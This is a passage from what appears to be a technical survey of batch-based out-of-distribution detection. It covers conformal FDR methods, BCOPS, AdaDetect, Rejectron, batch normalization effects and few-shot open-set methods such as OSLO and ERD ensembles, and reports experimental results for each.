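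The FDR guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas a user typically has just one. With 100 calibration inputs, a cut-off of 0.1 should flag at most 10% of ID inputs on average, but for roughly one calibration set in twenty it flags more than 15%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment leads to fewer detections because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of wrong flags rather than its average.

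### The limit set by calibration data

A conformal p-value computed from n calibration inputs is at least 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target, the procedure flags k inputs only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/10,000. The smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, meets this limit only when k is at least 10, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten.

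The procedure can flag exactly ten inputs only if all ten score higher than every calibration input. It can also flag twenty if at most one calibration input scores as high as the lowest-scoring of them. But if the only OOD inputs are five images of pure static, it will usually flag nothing, however high they score.

Deng and Fu (2026) state in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the number of flags is always either zero or at least m/(α(n + 1)). Flagging a single input out of 1,000 therefore takes about 10,000 calibration inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjusted p-values raise the minimum from 10 flags to 46.

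If the batch grows to 10,000 inputs and the calibration set stays the same size, the minimum rises to 100 flags. This does little harm if the number of OOD inputs also grows tenfold, but if that number stays fixed, the OOD inputs can go undetected.

Deng and Fu also study randomised p-values, which replace each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. These preserve the FDR guarantee and can go below the usual minimum. A lone image of static in a batch of 1,000 would then have about a 10% chance of being flagged. Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores breaks the guarantee. They conclude that randomisation does not generally make up for a small calibration set.

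### Learning the score from the same batch

As the previous section explained, a classifier that separates the batch from the training data can learn the best ranking. But its scores are not safe to use in conformal p-values if the calibration inputs were part of the training data, because a flexible classifier may memorise which images came from the batch and give high scores even to the ID ones.

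BCOPS, the method in Guan and Tibshirani's *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019), avoids this by splitting both the labelled training data and the batch into halves. For each known class, it trains a classifier on one half to separate that class from the batch. It then uses the classifier to score the other half, and compares each test input with the held-out training inputs of the class. If the test input looks less typical of the class than at least a share 1 − α of them, BCOPS rules out the class. It labels an input OOD if it rules out every known class. The halves then swap roles, so every input in the batch gets a decision.

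BCOPS rules out an input's true class with probability at most α, however poor the classifier is, so its false positive rate is also at most α. The guarantee requires the test inputs of each class to be exchangeable with that class's training inputs, but the class proportions may change. If a hospital sees more pneumonia in winter, the guarantee still holds, whereas a plain classifier trained to distinguish the batch from the training data might treat the extra pneumonia cases as OOD. BCOPS does not limit the FDR, though, and the opening example shows that more than half of the flags can be wrong at a 5% false positive rate.

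In a simulation with two known classes and ten features, a third of the 1,500 test inputs were outliers that differed from the known classes mainly in one feature. With α at 5%, BCOPS flagged 84% of the outliers, a density rule flagged 46%, and a method that compared each class with the training data as a whole flagged 20%. On handwritten digits, BCOPS was the best of the three at detecting unseen digits, but slightly worse than the third method at labelling known ones.

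AdaDetect, by Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, learns from the batch and also limits the FDR. It has four steps:

1. Split the ID data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Combine the calibration part with the batch, and train a classifier to separate this pool from the training part.
3. Use the classifier to score the pool, and calculate each test input's p-value from the calibration scores.
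4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The classifier has no information about which inputs in the pool came from the batch. If it memorises the pool, it raises the scores of calibration inputs and ID test inputs alike, so their ranks remain fair. The FDR is at most (1 − π)α with any classifier, and a bad one causes fewer detections rather than more wrong flags.

Marandon and colleagues assume that the ID data and the ID inputs in the batch are exchangeable, given the OOD inputs. This allows some dependence between inputs. A scanner quirk that affects all the X-rays equally doesn't violate the assumption, but one that affects only this week's does. A change in the proportions of known classes also violates it, although BCOPS allows such a change.

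Adding calibration inputs to the pool dilutes the OOD inputs. If the batch has 1,000 inputs, 50 of them OOD, adding 1,000 calibration inputs cuts the OOD share π from 5% to 2.5%. The ideal ranking stays the same, but it becomes harder to learn, since the earlier bound on missed OOD inputs grows in proportion to 1/π.

Splitting the ID data also leaves fewer inputs for training, because some are set aside for calibration. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) remove the split in *Full conformal novelty detection*. In one version of their method, they take each test input in turn, add it to the ID data, and train a new score on this enlarged set and the rest of the batch. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 for ID inputs. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values limits the FDR regardless of how the e-values depend on one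 another.

With 2,000 ID inputs, an even split leaves 1,000 for calibration, which makes the minimum ten flags in a batch of 1,000. The basic form of the new method uses all 2,000, which lowers the minimum to five, but it trains a separate score for each test input and so takes 1,000 training runs. Another version needs less computation because it trains one score for the whole batch. That score must treat the ID data and the batch interchangeably, so training cannot contrast them.

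### Abstaining when test inputs can be anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a classifier that may abstain can avoid mistakes on arbitrary test inputs while still labelling most ID ones. The FDR methods, by contrast, do not check whether a classifier's labels are correct. The test inputs may come from an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm. An inductive system has no defence against an adversary who finds one input that it accepts and mislabels, then submits that input thousands of times. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the cluster is visible only when the inputs are examined as a batch.

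Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that one fixed rule labels both training and test inputs correctly, and that this rule belongs to a known set of two-class classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the labelled training data.
2. Search the set for a classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
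3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to label the remaining inputs.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each classifier in the set labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The training inputs all lie between −4 and 4 and are all negative, so h labels everything negative. A fifth of the batch lies between 6 and 7. A classifier that labels this interval positive agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees on 20% of the batch. If ε is 5%, Rejectron rejects those inputs. The remaining candidates can only differ from h in gaps between training inputs or outside the training range. The algorithm stops once no such region contains more than 5% of the batch.

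At that point, the accepted inputs that h labels wrongly make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. The true labelling rule is a candidate in step 2, so if h made more mistakes than that, the algorithm would have found a large disagreement and continued. Rejectron never rejects training inputs, because every candidate agrees with h on all of them. It therefore rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

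To state the guarantee, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a test set of n ID inputs, any number of which the adversary then replaces. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, and let n also be the number of training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that h mislabels and the share of the original ID inputs that Rejectron would reject are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

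when ε is set to ε*. If d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 17% for 10,000 inputs and 2% for a million. No algorithm can improve on the order of √(d/n) in general, and a large training set cannot compensate for a small batch.

Rejectron is not quite an OOD detector, because it can accept a few obvious outliers, which cannot cause many mistakes, and any number of OOD inputs if all the candidate classifiers agree on their labels. Its guarantee also weakens if no candidate classifier is perfect. If the best one makes errors on 1% of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can always keep mistakes and false rejections both below about 3.5%.

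Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trained one classifier to separate the batch from the training data and rejected inputs that this classifier confidently assigned to the batch. In one test set, half of the inputs were near-copies of a few letters that a letter classifier had mislabelled. In a second test set, capital letters replaced the near-copies. SelectiveNet, an inductive network that can abstain, had an error rate of 77% on the first set and 0.8% on the second. With a suitable threshold, the simplified version made few errors on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

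Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtain a stronger bound by giving abstention a price. Each mistake costs 1 and each abstention costs a smaller amount, a. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and calculates what the loss would be if that classifier were the true rule. It then chooses where to abstain so that the largest of these losses is as small as possible. The expected loss per test input is at most

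a · TV(P, Q) + (2d log₂ 3n)/n,

where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a share π of the batch is OOD and the rest follows the training distribution, it is at most π.

For example, if a = 0.2, π = 10%, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. A user who knew which inputs were OOD and abstained on exactly those would incur a loss of 0.02. The remaining 0.03 is about what the standard theory guarantees without any OOD inputs. This second term shrinks roughly as d/n, much faster than Rejectron's bound, because the algorithm minimises one combined loss and does not have to limit false rejections separately.

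Both methods require finding the best classifier in the set, which is often infeasible. Neural-network detectors use the same idea of looking for disagreement, but they lack these guarantees.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a solution to a seemingly easier task, accepting or rejecting a whole test set, into a method that rejects individual inputs, as Rejectron does. If none of the classifiers considered is perfect, allowing fewer false rejections loosens the limit on mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, where a system that imitates an expert can hand control back to the expert.

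### Judging inputs one at a time

Computing a conformal p-value for one test input does not require the rest of the batch. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less keeps the false positive rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, however, depends on every p-value in the batch, so it cannot be set until all the inputs have arrived.

Statisticians have developed rules that limit the FDR as tests arrive, but *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) points out that conformal p-values from one fixed calibration set do not meet the conditions of the rules it considers. It therefore adds each input to the calibration set after judging it, which makes the p-values of ID inputs independent. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also uses feedback, and assumes that the correct answer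 is revealed after each decision. In an illustration with 20 CIFAR-10 images, its method flagged eight, one of them wrongly, while three existing rules flagged none. An example this small is little evidence of how often the method would do better.

A stored batch preserves more of the guarantees. BCOPS can apply its trained classifiers to a new input and keep the same limit on false positives, because neither the new input nor the held-out training inputs were used to train them. AdaDetect cannot do the same, because its classifier was trained on the calibration inputs but not on the new input, so the two are no longer exchangeable. Keeping the calibration set out of training would solve this.

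Rejectron produces a rule that applies to any later input. If future inputs come from the same distribution as the stored batch, Goldwasser and colleagues still guarantee few mistakes and few false rejections, but with weaker bounds. With a million inputs in each sample and the same d and δ as before, the bounds rise from 2% for both to 6.8% for mistakes and 3.4% for false rejections. Kalai and Kanade judge a new input by swapping it for one of the inputs in the stored batch and running their algorithm again. The bound on the expected loss stays the same, but each new input requires a full run. These guarantees are semi-supervised, so they do not cover kinds of input that first appear later.

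Without a stored batch, an algorithm needs some other source of information. In the model of *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), an adversary inserts any number of inputs into a stream of ID inputs. The learner must label each input or abstain, and then sees the correct label. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on inserted inputs, so it aims to make few mistakes overall and abstain on few ID inputs.

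*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the ID distribution. For d = 10 and a stream of 10,000 inputs, the algorithm makes at most 320 mistakes and abstains on at most two ID inputs on average.

The task is harder when the ID distribution is unknown. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. For a stream of T inputs, mistakes and false abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4). The later paper reduces both rates to √T and proves that no algorithm can improve both at once. It also covers the case where the learner sees the correct label only if it made a prediction. Even then,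 the learner gets labels that an ordinary OOD detector would not have.

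## Experiments that compare the two settings directly

The theorem behind batch-trained detection guarantees the best ranking only when the batch and the training set are both large. Blanchard and colleagues also tested the idea on 18 mostly small datasets with 2 to 300 features. They treated one of each dataset's two classes as ID and the other as OOD, and trained without labelled OOD inputs.

### Kernel density detectors on 18 datasets

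All the detectors used kernel density estimates, which sum small bumps placed on every data point. The inductive detector applied the density rule, and the batch-trained detector ranked inputs by the ratio of batch density to ID density.

Both detectors use the same kind of estimate, so differences between them come mostly from the batch. The width of the bumps also differs, because Blanchard and colleagues tuned it to separate the training data from uniform noise for the inductive detector and from the batch for the transductive one. A one-class support vector machine, which is also inductive, performed about as well as the inductive density rule, so the baseline was not unusually weak.

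In the semi-supervised version, the batch-trained detector learned from half of the test set and ranked the other half. In the transductive version, it learned from the whole test set and ranked those same inputs. The team discarded inputs to get the π they wanted and averaged the results over many random splits.

At π = 50%, the batch raised the semi-supervised AUROC on 14 of the 18 datasets. On the splice dataset it rose from 0.415 to 0.935, while on breast-cancer it fell slightly, from 0.654 to 0.643. At π = 10%, the batch raised it on only seven datasets, and on the heart dataset it fell from 0.793 to 0.593. At π = 0, the batch-trained detector scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on every dataset, which is close to chance.

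Blanchard and colleagues also tested three versions of their hybrid, with artificial points numbering 10%, 50% or 100% of the batch size. Averaging the AUROCs over all 18 datasets gives the following, with the 50% version as the hybrid:

| OOD share π | Inductive | Batch-trained, new inputs | Batch-trained, same batch | Hybrid, new inputs | Hybrid, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
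| 20% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.51 | – | 0.70 | – |

A few datasets have a large effect on these averages. On splice, ionosphere and web, the inductive detector did worse than chance, which left a lot of room for the batch to improve detection. At π = 20%, the batch-trained detector had the higher semi-supervised average but did worse than the inductive detector on ten of the 18 datasets.

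Blanchard and colleagues ranked the five detectors on each dataset, from 1 (best) to 5, and compared their average ranks. Two detectors differed significantly, at the 10% level, if their average ranks were more than 1.30 apart. At π = 50%, the batch-trained detector was clearly better than the inductive one, with average ranks of 1.94 and 4.28 on new inputs and 1.44 and 4.44 on the same batch. At π = 0, the inductive detector was better, with an average rank of 1.89 against 4.39 for the batch-trained one. At 10% and 20%, the inductive detector had a slightly better average rank on both new inputs and the same batch, but not significantly.

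A hybrid had the best average rank at both 10% and 20%, though its lead over the inductive detector was never significant. The best amount of artificial data fell as π rose, as the theory predicts. At π = 0, the hybrid's average AUROC was close to the inductive detector's, as intended.

The batch helped most on datasets with many features. All seven datasets where results improved at π = 10% in the semi-supervised version had at least 20 features. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the density rule's assumption of uniformly spread OOD inputs becomes less realistic as the number of features grows.

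The experiment does not separate the effect of the share of OOD inputs from the effect of their number. Each half of the heart test set has about 28 ID inputs, so at π = 10% the detector had only about three OOD inputs to learn from. On the mushrooms dataset, it had over a hundred at the same π, and the AUROC rose from 0.945 to 0.995. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the number matters.

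The transductive detector did slightly better in the table, but it learned from twice as many unlabelled inputs, which Blanchard and colleagues consider a likely reason for its advantage. The table therefore doesn't show that classifying the batch a detector learned from is easier than classifying new inputs.

The settings also differ because, when the detector scores an input that it learned from, that input's own bump adds a fixed amount to the batch density. Dividing this amount by the ID density raises the score more where the ID density is low, so the transductive detector behaves partly like the density rule. This could help or hurt, depending on where the OOD inputs lie.

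### Batch normalization as hidden access to the batch

A neural network's output for one input can depend on the rest of its batch even if nobody intended it. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which replace each activation a with γ(a − m)/s + β, where m and s are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. During training, m and s come from the current batch. After training, people normally switch the network to averages stored from the training data, so that each input's result no longer depends on the others. If nobody makes the switch, the network remains transductive because it still computes m and s from the test batch.

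*TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of hidden dependence in few-shot classification, where a classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples. MAML, a widely used method, took its normalization statistics from the test images, and later methods did the same, usually without this being stated in the papers. With five classes of handwritten character and one labelled example of each, MAML labelled 98.4% of test images correctly when it processed them together, but only 21.6% when it processed them one at a time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

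This drop greatly exaggerates the value of the batch, because the network had learned to depend on it. Bronskill and colleagues also trained a version that takes its statistics from the labelled examples and the one image it is classifying. That version reached 94.4%, only four percentage points lower than with the batch. On a larger collection of tasks, the same approach was more accurate on average than normalizing with the test batch.

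MAML's accuracy was also 21.6% when it processed one class at a time. An example with a single activation shows why. Suppose that the activation has a mean of 0 for ID images and 2 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Ignoring γ and β, an activation of 2 becomes:

| Source of the statistics | Mean m | Standard deviation s | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from ID training data | 0 | 1 | 2 |
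| Batch with only OOD images | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Batch with 10% OOD images | 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.54 |

In a batch from one source, normalization removes whatever the images have in common, including the features that identify their class. This hurts classification, but the size of the change, from 2 to 0, can be used to detect that the whole batch is unusual. In the mixed batch, the layer applies the same shift and scale to every image. An ID image with an activation of 2 also changes to 1.54, so the change in this activation can't be used to identify the OOD images.

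### Why batches from one source make detection easier

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, turned this change into a detection score. They used generative models, which learn to assign a likelihood to every image. A RealNVP model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, although OOD images should have low likelihoods. Using low likelihood as the score therefore gave an AUROC of 0.07.

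The result changed when they let the model normalize with statistics from the test batch. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a higher number means that the model considers the images less likely:

| Test images | Stored statistics | Batch's own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| House numbers (OOD) | 2.44 | 11.10 |

Song and colleagues score an image by placing it in batches of 64 that mix test and training images. They compute its likelihood once when test images make up 10% of the batch and once when they make up 90%. A large difference between the two likelihoods suggests that the image is OOD. The AUROC was at least 0.97 in 15 of 16 combinations of model and OOD dataset, including 1.00 on the house numbers, and 0.89 in the other.

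However, the score is defined so that all the test images in a batch come from the same source. An OOD image is batched only with other OOD images and known training images, and an ID image is never batched with an OOD one. The detector therefore has to decide whether a group of test images is OOD, rather than which images in a mixed group are.

Even a weak score can be enough to tell whether a whole batch is ID or OOD. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images. Scoring each image individually gives an AUROC of 0.64. If each batch contains 64 images that are all ID or all OOD, and the detector gives every image its batch's average score, the standard deviation falls to 1/8 and the AUROC rises to 0.998. If each batch is half ID and half OOD, averaging gives both kinds of image in a batch the same score, so it cannot separate them.

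Song and colleagues also compared stored statistics with those of batches containing a lower share of test images, 15%. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.92 on house numbers and two collections of photographs. They conclude that the method can find OOD images reliably even when few of the test samples are OOD. But the other 85% of each batch were known training images, and the ten or so test images still shared one source. The experiment shows that a smaller group gives a weaker signal, but it doesn't test batches whose test images come from different sources.

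The gain would also be smaller against a better inductive baseline. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) finds that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes RealNVP, mostly learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours when they are trained on raw pixels. They therefore assign high likelihood to any smooth, simple image.

The same work trains RealNVP on features from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Without a batch, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.73 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. With house numbers or photographs of faces as the ID data, the AUROC was close to 1. These detectors benefited from the labelled photographs used to train the feature network, so the comparison is not strictly fair to Song and colleagues. But the results do show that much of the failure came from scoring pixels, which a user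 can avoid without collecting a batch.

### Later detectors that normalize mixed batches

Four years later, *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) openly used normalization on mixed batches. Its experiments include two versions of a pre-trained image classifier, one whose normalization layers use stored statistics and one whose layers use the test batch's statistics. On noisy CIFAR-100 images with 1% anomalies, the AUROC was 0.76 with stored statistics and 0.63 with batch statistics. With 20% anomalies, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.60. On scans of organs, the two versions performed about equally, barely above chance.

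Simply switching the statistics therefore did not help in mixed batches. Li and colleagues got better results by training a network to use them. Their method, Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR), trains on many small detection problems. In each one, most of the batch comes from one distribution and the rest from others. The network learns to place the majority near a fixed centre and the rest far away, and each sample's score is its distance from the centre.

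Most of a test batch may belong to a class that the network has never seen. On scans of organs absent from training, one version of ACR had an AUROC of 0.81 with 1% anomalies and 0.78 with 10%, while a fixed detector scored about 0.50. That gap doesn't measure how much a batch would help an ordinary OOD detector, because the fixed detector had no information about which organ counted as normal. In this task, the batch defines what is ID and also provides OOD examples.

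The same ability is useful when ID data drift. Li and colleagues trained detectors on network traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on traffic from 2014 and 2015. All ten fixed detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to attackers making their traffic look more normal. ACR reached an AUROC of about 0.62, and one version's score barely changed as the share of attacks rose from 1% to 20%.

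The effect of the OOD share, π, depends on the transductive detector. ACR requires most of every batch to be ID. If OOD inputs were the majority, the network would treat them as normal. A batch-trained detector that also compares the batch with ID data from the same period does not need this assumption, and in Blanchard and colleagues' experiments it did best when π was highest.

### When a classifier assumes that every input is familiar

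Other transductive methods get worse at detection because they assume that there are no OOD inputs. Few-shot classifiers often use unlabelled test images to refine their estimate of each class, assuming that every image belongs to a known class (the closed-set assumption). *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when some images belong to unknown classes.

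Each task has five known classes, with one or five labelled images per class. The unlabelled batch has 15 images from each known class and 15 from each of five unknown classes, so it contains 150 images and π is 50%. The features come from a network that was trained on different classes and stays fixed during the task. The methods must label the ID images and rank all 150 by how likely they are to be OOD.

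The same group's follow-up, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, repeated the comparison and added a new method, OSLO. These are some of its results on mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes:

| Method | Uses the batch | Accuracy, 1 label per class | AUROC, 1 label per class | AUROC, 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
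| SimpleShot | No | 65.9% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | No | – | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TIM | Yes | 67.5% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LaplacianShot | Yes | 70.6% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| OSLO | Yes | 71.7% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

SimpleShot compares each image with the average of each class's labelled examples. TIM and LaplacianShot are transductive classifiers that make the closed-set assumption. Both classified ID images more accurately than SimpleShot but detected OOD images less well. All three used the highest class probability as their detection score, so the choice of score does not explain the difference. The three other closed-set methods in the study also detected OOD images less well than SimpleShot and nearest neighbours.

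In TIM, the damage comes from adjusting the prototypes, the points in feature space that represent the classes, until predictions for the batch are confident. Before the adjustment, an image from an unknown class might get probabilities spread across all five known classes, which would help to identify it as unfamiliar. The adjustment removes this evidence by pushing the image towards one of those classes. Boudiaf and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images typically start out where the push towards confidence is strongest, so TIM prioritises them over familiar ones.

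### Two ways to make room for unfamiliar inputs

The 2022 paper's solution, OSTIM, adds a sixth class to TIM for images that belong to none of the five known classes. An image's score for the sixth class is the negative of its average similarity to the five known classes' prototypes. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to one known class and −0.1 to each of the others has an average of 0.1, so the sixth class scores −0.1 and the class at 0.9 scores highest. If an image has a similarity of −0.2 to all five, the sixth class scores highest, at 0.2. OSTIM can therefore make confident predictions for both images without forcing the second into a known class.

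On mini-ImageNet, OSTIM had an AUROC of 0.74 with one labelled image per class and 0.84 with five. In the same experiments, TIM scored 0.62 and 0.67, and nearest neighbours 0.70 and 0.77.

Most of OSTIM's detection advantage may come from the extra class rather than from learning on the batch. On tiered-ImageNet, a larger collection, the area under its precision-recall curve was 77.5% before it adjusted any prototypes and 78.7% afterwards. A random ranking would get about 50%. The adjustment improved classification more, raising accuracy from 71.6% to 74.8%. However, the starting point was not fully inductive, because OSTIM first subtracts the average features of the whole task, including the batch. When it instead subtracted the average features of the network's original training data, the final area was 77.1%.

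OSLO keeps the five classes but reduces the influence of images that fit none of them. It gives each unlabelled image i a weight ξᵢ between 0 and 1, where a low weight means that the image is probably OOD. It also gives the image a share zᵢₖ in each class k, and models each class as a round cloud of points with centre μₖ. Writing φ(xᵢ) for the image's features and p(xᵢ, k) for how well they fit class k, it repeats three steps:

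1. Set ξᵢ = σ((1/λ₁) Σₖ zᵢₖ log p(xᵢ, k)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Images that fit their assigned classes well get a high weight.
2. Make zᵢₖ proportional to p(xᵢ, k) raised to the power ξᵢ/λ₂. If the weight is close to 0, the image's shares are almost equal across the classes.
3. Move each centre μₖ to the average of the features φ(xᵢ), weighting each image by ξᵢzᵢₖ.

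The constants λ₁ and λ₂ control how gradual the weights and shares are. Labelled images always have a weight of 1 and belong entirely to their own class. The final OOD score is 1 − ξᵢ.

For example, suppose a class has one labelled image at 0 on a line, and the method has assigned it two unlabelled images, at 1 and 6. A plain average would move the centre to 2.33, making the image at 6 look more familiar. If the weights are 1 for the labelled image, 0.9 for the image at 1 and 0.1 for the image at 6, the centre moves only to 0.75.

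Boudiaf and colleagues measured the effect of these weights on mini-ImageNet with one labelled image per class:

| Version of OSLO | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After the first calculation of the weights | 66.6% | 0.72 |
| Learns from the batch but ignores the weights | 69.4% | 0.65 |
| Learns from the batch and uses the weights | 71.7% | 0.75 |

This is the clearest evidence that the closed-set assumption, rather than the use of a batch, causes the failure. The features, images and class model are the same in all three rows. Learning from the batch made detection worse when every image had equal weight, and better when OSLO could give unfamiliar images less weight. As with OSTIM, the first row is not fully inductive, because the features were already centred on the task average.

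OSLO's lead over the best inductive detectors was smaller than its lead over the closed-set methods. On mini-ImageNet, OSLO's AUROC was 0.75 with one labelled image per class and 0.83 with five, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for the best inductive results. Boudiaf and colleagues took those inductive results from the paper on a method called TANE-G. On tiered-ImageNet, OSLO's lead was about five percentage points with either one or five labelled images per class.

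The gain also held with larger networks. On photographs of fungi, OSLO's AUROC was between 6.7 and 9.5 percentage points higher than that of nearest neighbours across nine pre-trained networks of three designs. The team did not retune OSLO for any of them.

Few-shot tasks provide far less ID data than ordinary OOD detection. With one labelled image per class, the detector starts with five ID images, and the batch contains another 75. The batch can therefore help by showing what the known classes look like, which thousands of ID training images would already show. On mini-ImageNet, OSLO's lead over nearest neighbours grew from 4.1 percentage points with one labelled image per class to 6.4 with five. If the extra ID images fully explained the lead, it should have shrunk as labelled images were added, although five per class is still very few.

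OSLO also needs a reasonably large batch. With one image from each known class and five OOD images, it did about as well as the inductive baseline. Its AUROC rose as the batch grew, unlike that of the other transductive methods in that test. The team kept π at 50% throughout, so OSLO always had as many OOD images as ID ones to learn from.

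## Experiments with image classifiers retrained on unlabelled inputs

Since 2019, several teams have tested whether using an unlabelled batch also improves OOD detection for ordinary image classifiers trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled images per class. They retrain the classifier on the batch and its original training data. The network has to learn to treat the batch's OOD images differently from its ID images without labels for either.

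### Maximum classifier discrepancy

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, use a network with two output layers, or heads. They first train both heads on the labelled ID data. Because the heads start from different random weights, they usually agree on ID images but often give different answers for OOD images. Fine-tuning on the batch then widens the difference. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the heads' class probabilities for image x, the loss is

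(classification loss on ID data) + max(m − average over the batch of [H(p₁(x)) − H(p₂(x))], 0).

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The second term pushes one head towards equal probabilities and the other towards certainty, until the average difference between their entropies reaches the margin m. On ID images, the classification loss counteracts this by training both heads to be confident and correct. The OOD score is the total absolute difference between the two heads' probabilities.

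The method, called MCD, is transductive because the batch is all or part of the test set. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and shrunken ImageNet photographs as the OOD data, MCD had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.716 when the highest class probability was used as the score.

The margin works best for a particular π. With ten classes, the entropy is at most 2.30. If half the batch is OOD and the heads' entropies differ as much as possible on those images alone, the average difference over the batch is 1.15, close to the margin of 1.2 that Yu and Aizawa chose. If a tenth of the batch is OOD, the average is only 0.23, so the loss keeps pushing the heads apart on ID images too.

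MCD did much worse on near OOD data. Țifrea and colleagues tested it on split CIFAR-10, where aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer are ID and the other five classes are OOD. MCD's two heads did not disagree enough about the OOD images, and its AUROC was 0.69 even with settings tuned on OOD images. An ordinary ensemble that never saw the batch scored 0.80.

### Giving the whole batch one arbitrary label

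Țifrea and colleagues designed ensembles with regularized disagreement (ERD) to produce stronger disagreement. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. Pick one of the known classes, such as "cat", and give that label to every image in the batch.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the training data and the relabelled batch together, stopping when its accuracy on held-out ID images is highest.
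4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a different label for each copy.
5. Score each image by how much the copies disagree about it.

Suppose three copies use the labels "aeroplane", "bird" and "cat" respectively. If the fine-tuning works, all three still classify an ID photograph of a deer as a deer. When the photograph shows a frog, which is OOD, one copy classifies it as an aeroplane, one as a bird and one as a cat.

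The disagreement between two copies with class probabilities f and g is ½ Σₖ |fₖ(x) − gₖ(x)|, and the score is the average disagreement over all pairs of copies. If every copy is certain of its answer, the score is 0 for the deer and 1 for the frog.

Ordinary ensembles usually average the copies' probabilities before calculating the entropy, which loses information about whether the copies disagree. Three copies that each assign all their probability to a different animal have the same average as three copies that each divide it equally among those animals. The pairwise score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. On split CIFAR-100, a five-copy ERD ensemble had an AUROC of 0.81 with the pairwise score and 0.63 with the entropy. The pairwise score did not help an ordinary ensemble, whose AUROC was 0.76 with it and 0.78 with the entropy, so the score is useful only after retraining has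 created real disagreement between the copies.

### Why early stopping spares ID inputs

Step 2 also mislabels most of the ID images in the batch. A large network could eventually memorise those labels, and the copies would then disagree about ID images too. Early stopping prevents this because the network learns the arbitrary label faster on OOD images than on ID images.

In the split CIFAR-10 experiment, the training set has 4,000 images of each known class. The batch has about 500 more of each, along with 2,500 OOD images. If the arbitrary label is "cat", the 500 deer in the batch are mislabelled, but the 4,000 in the training set are labelled correctly, so only 11% of the deer have the wrong label. To fit them, the network must find details that distinguish those photographs from the other deer. The OOD images are also all labelled "cat", but the training set contains no correctly labelled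 frogs or ships, so the network can fit them using general features.

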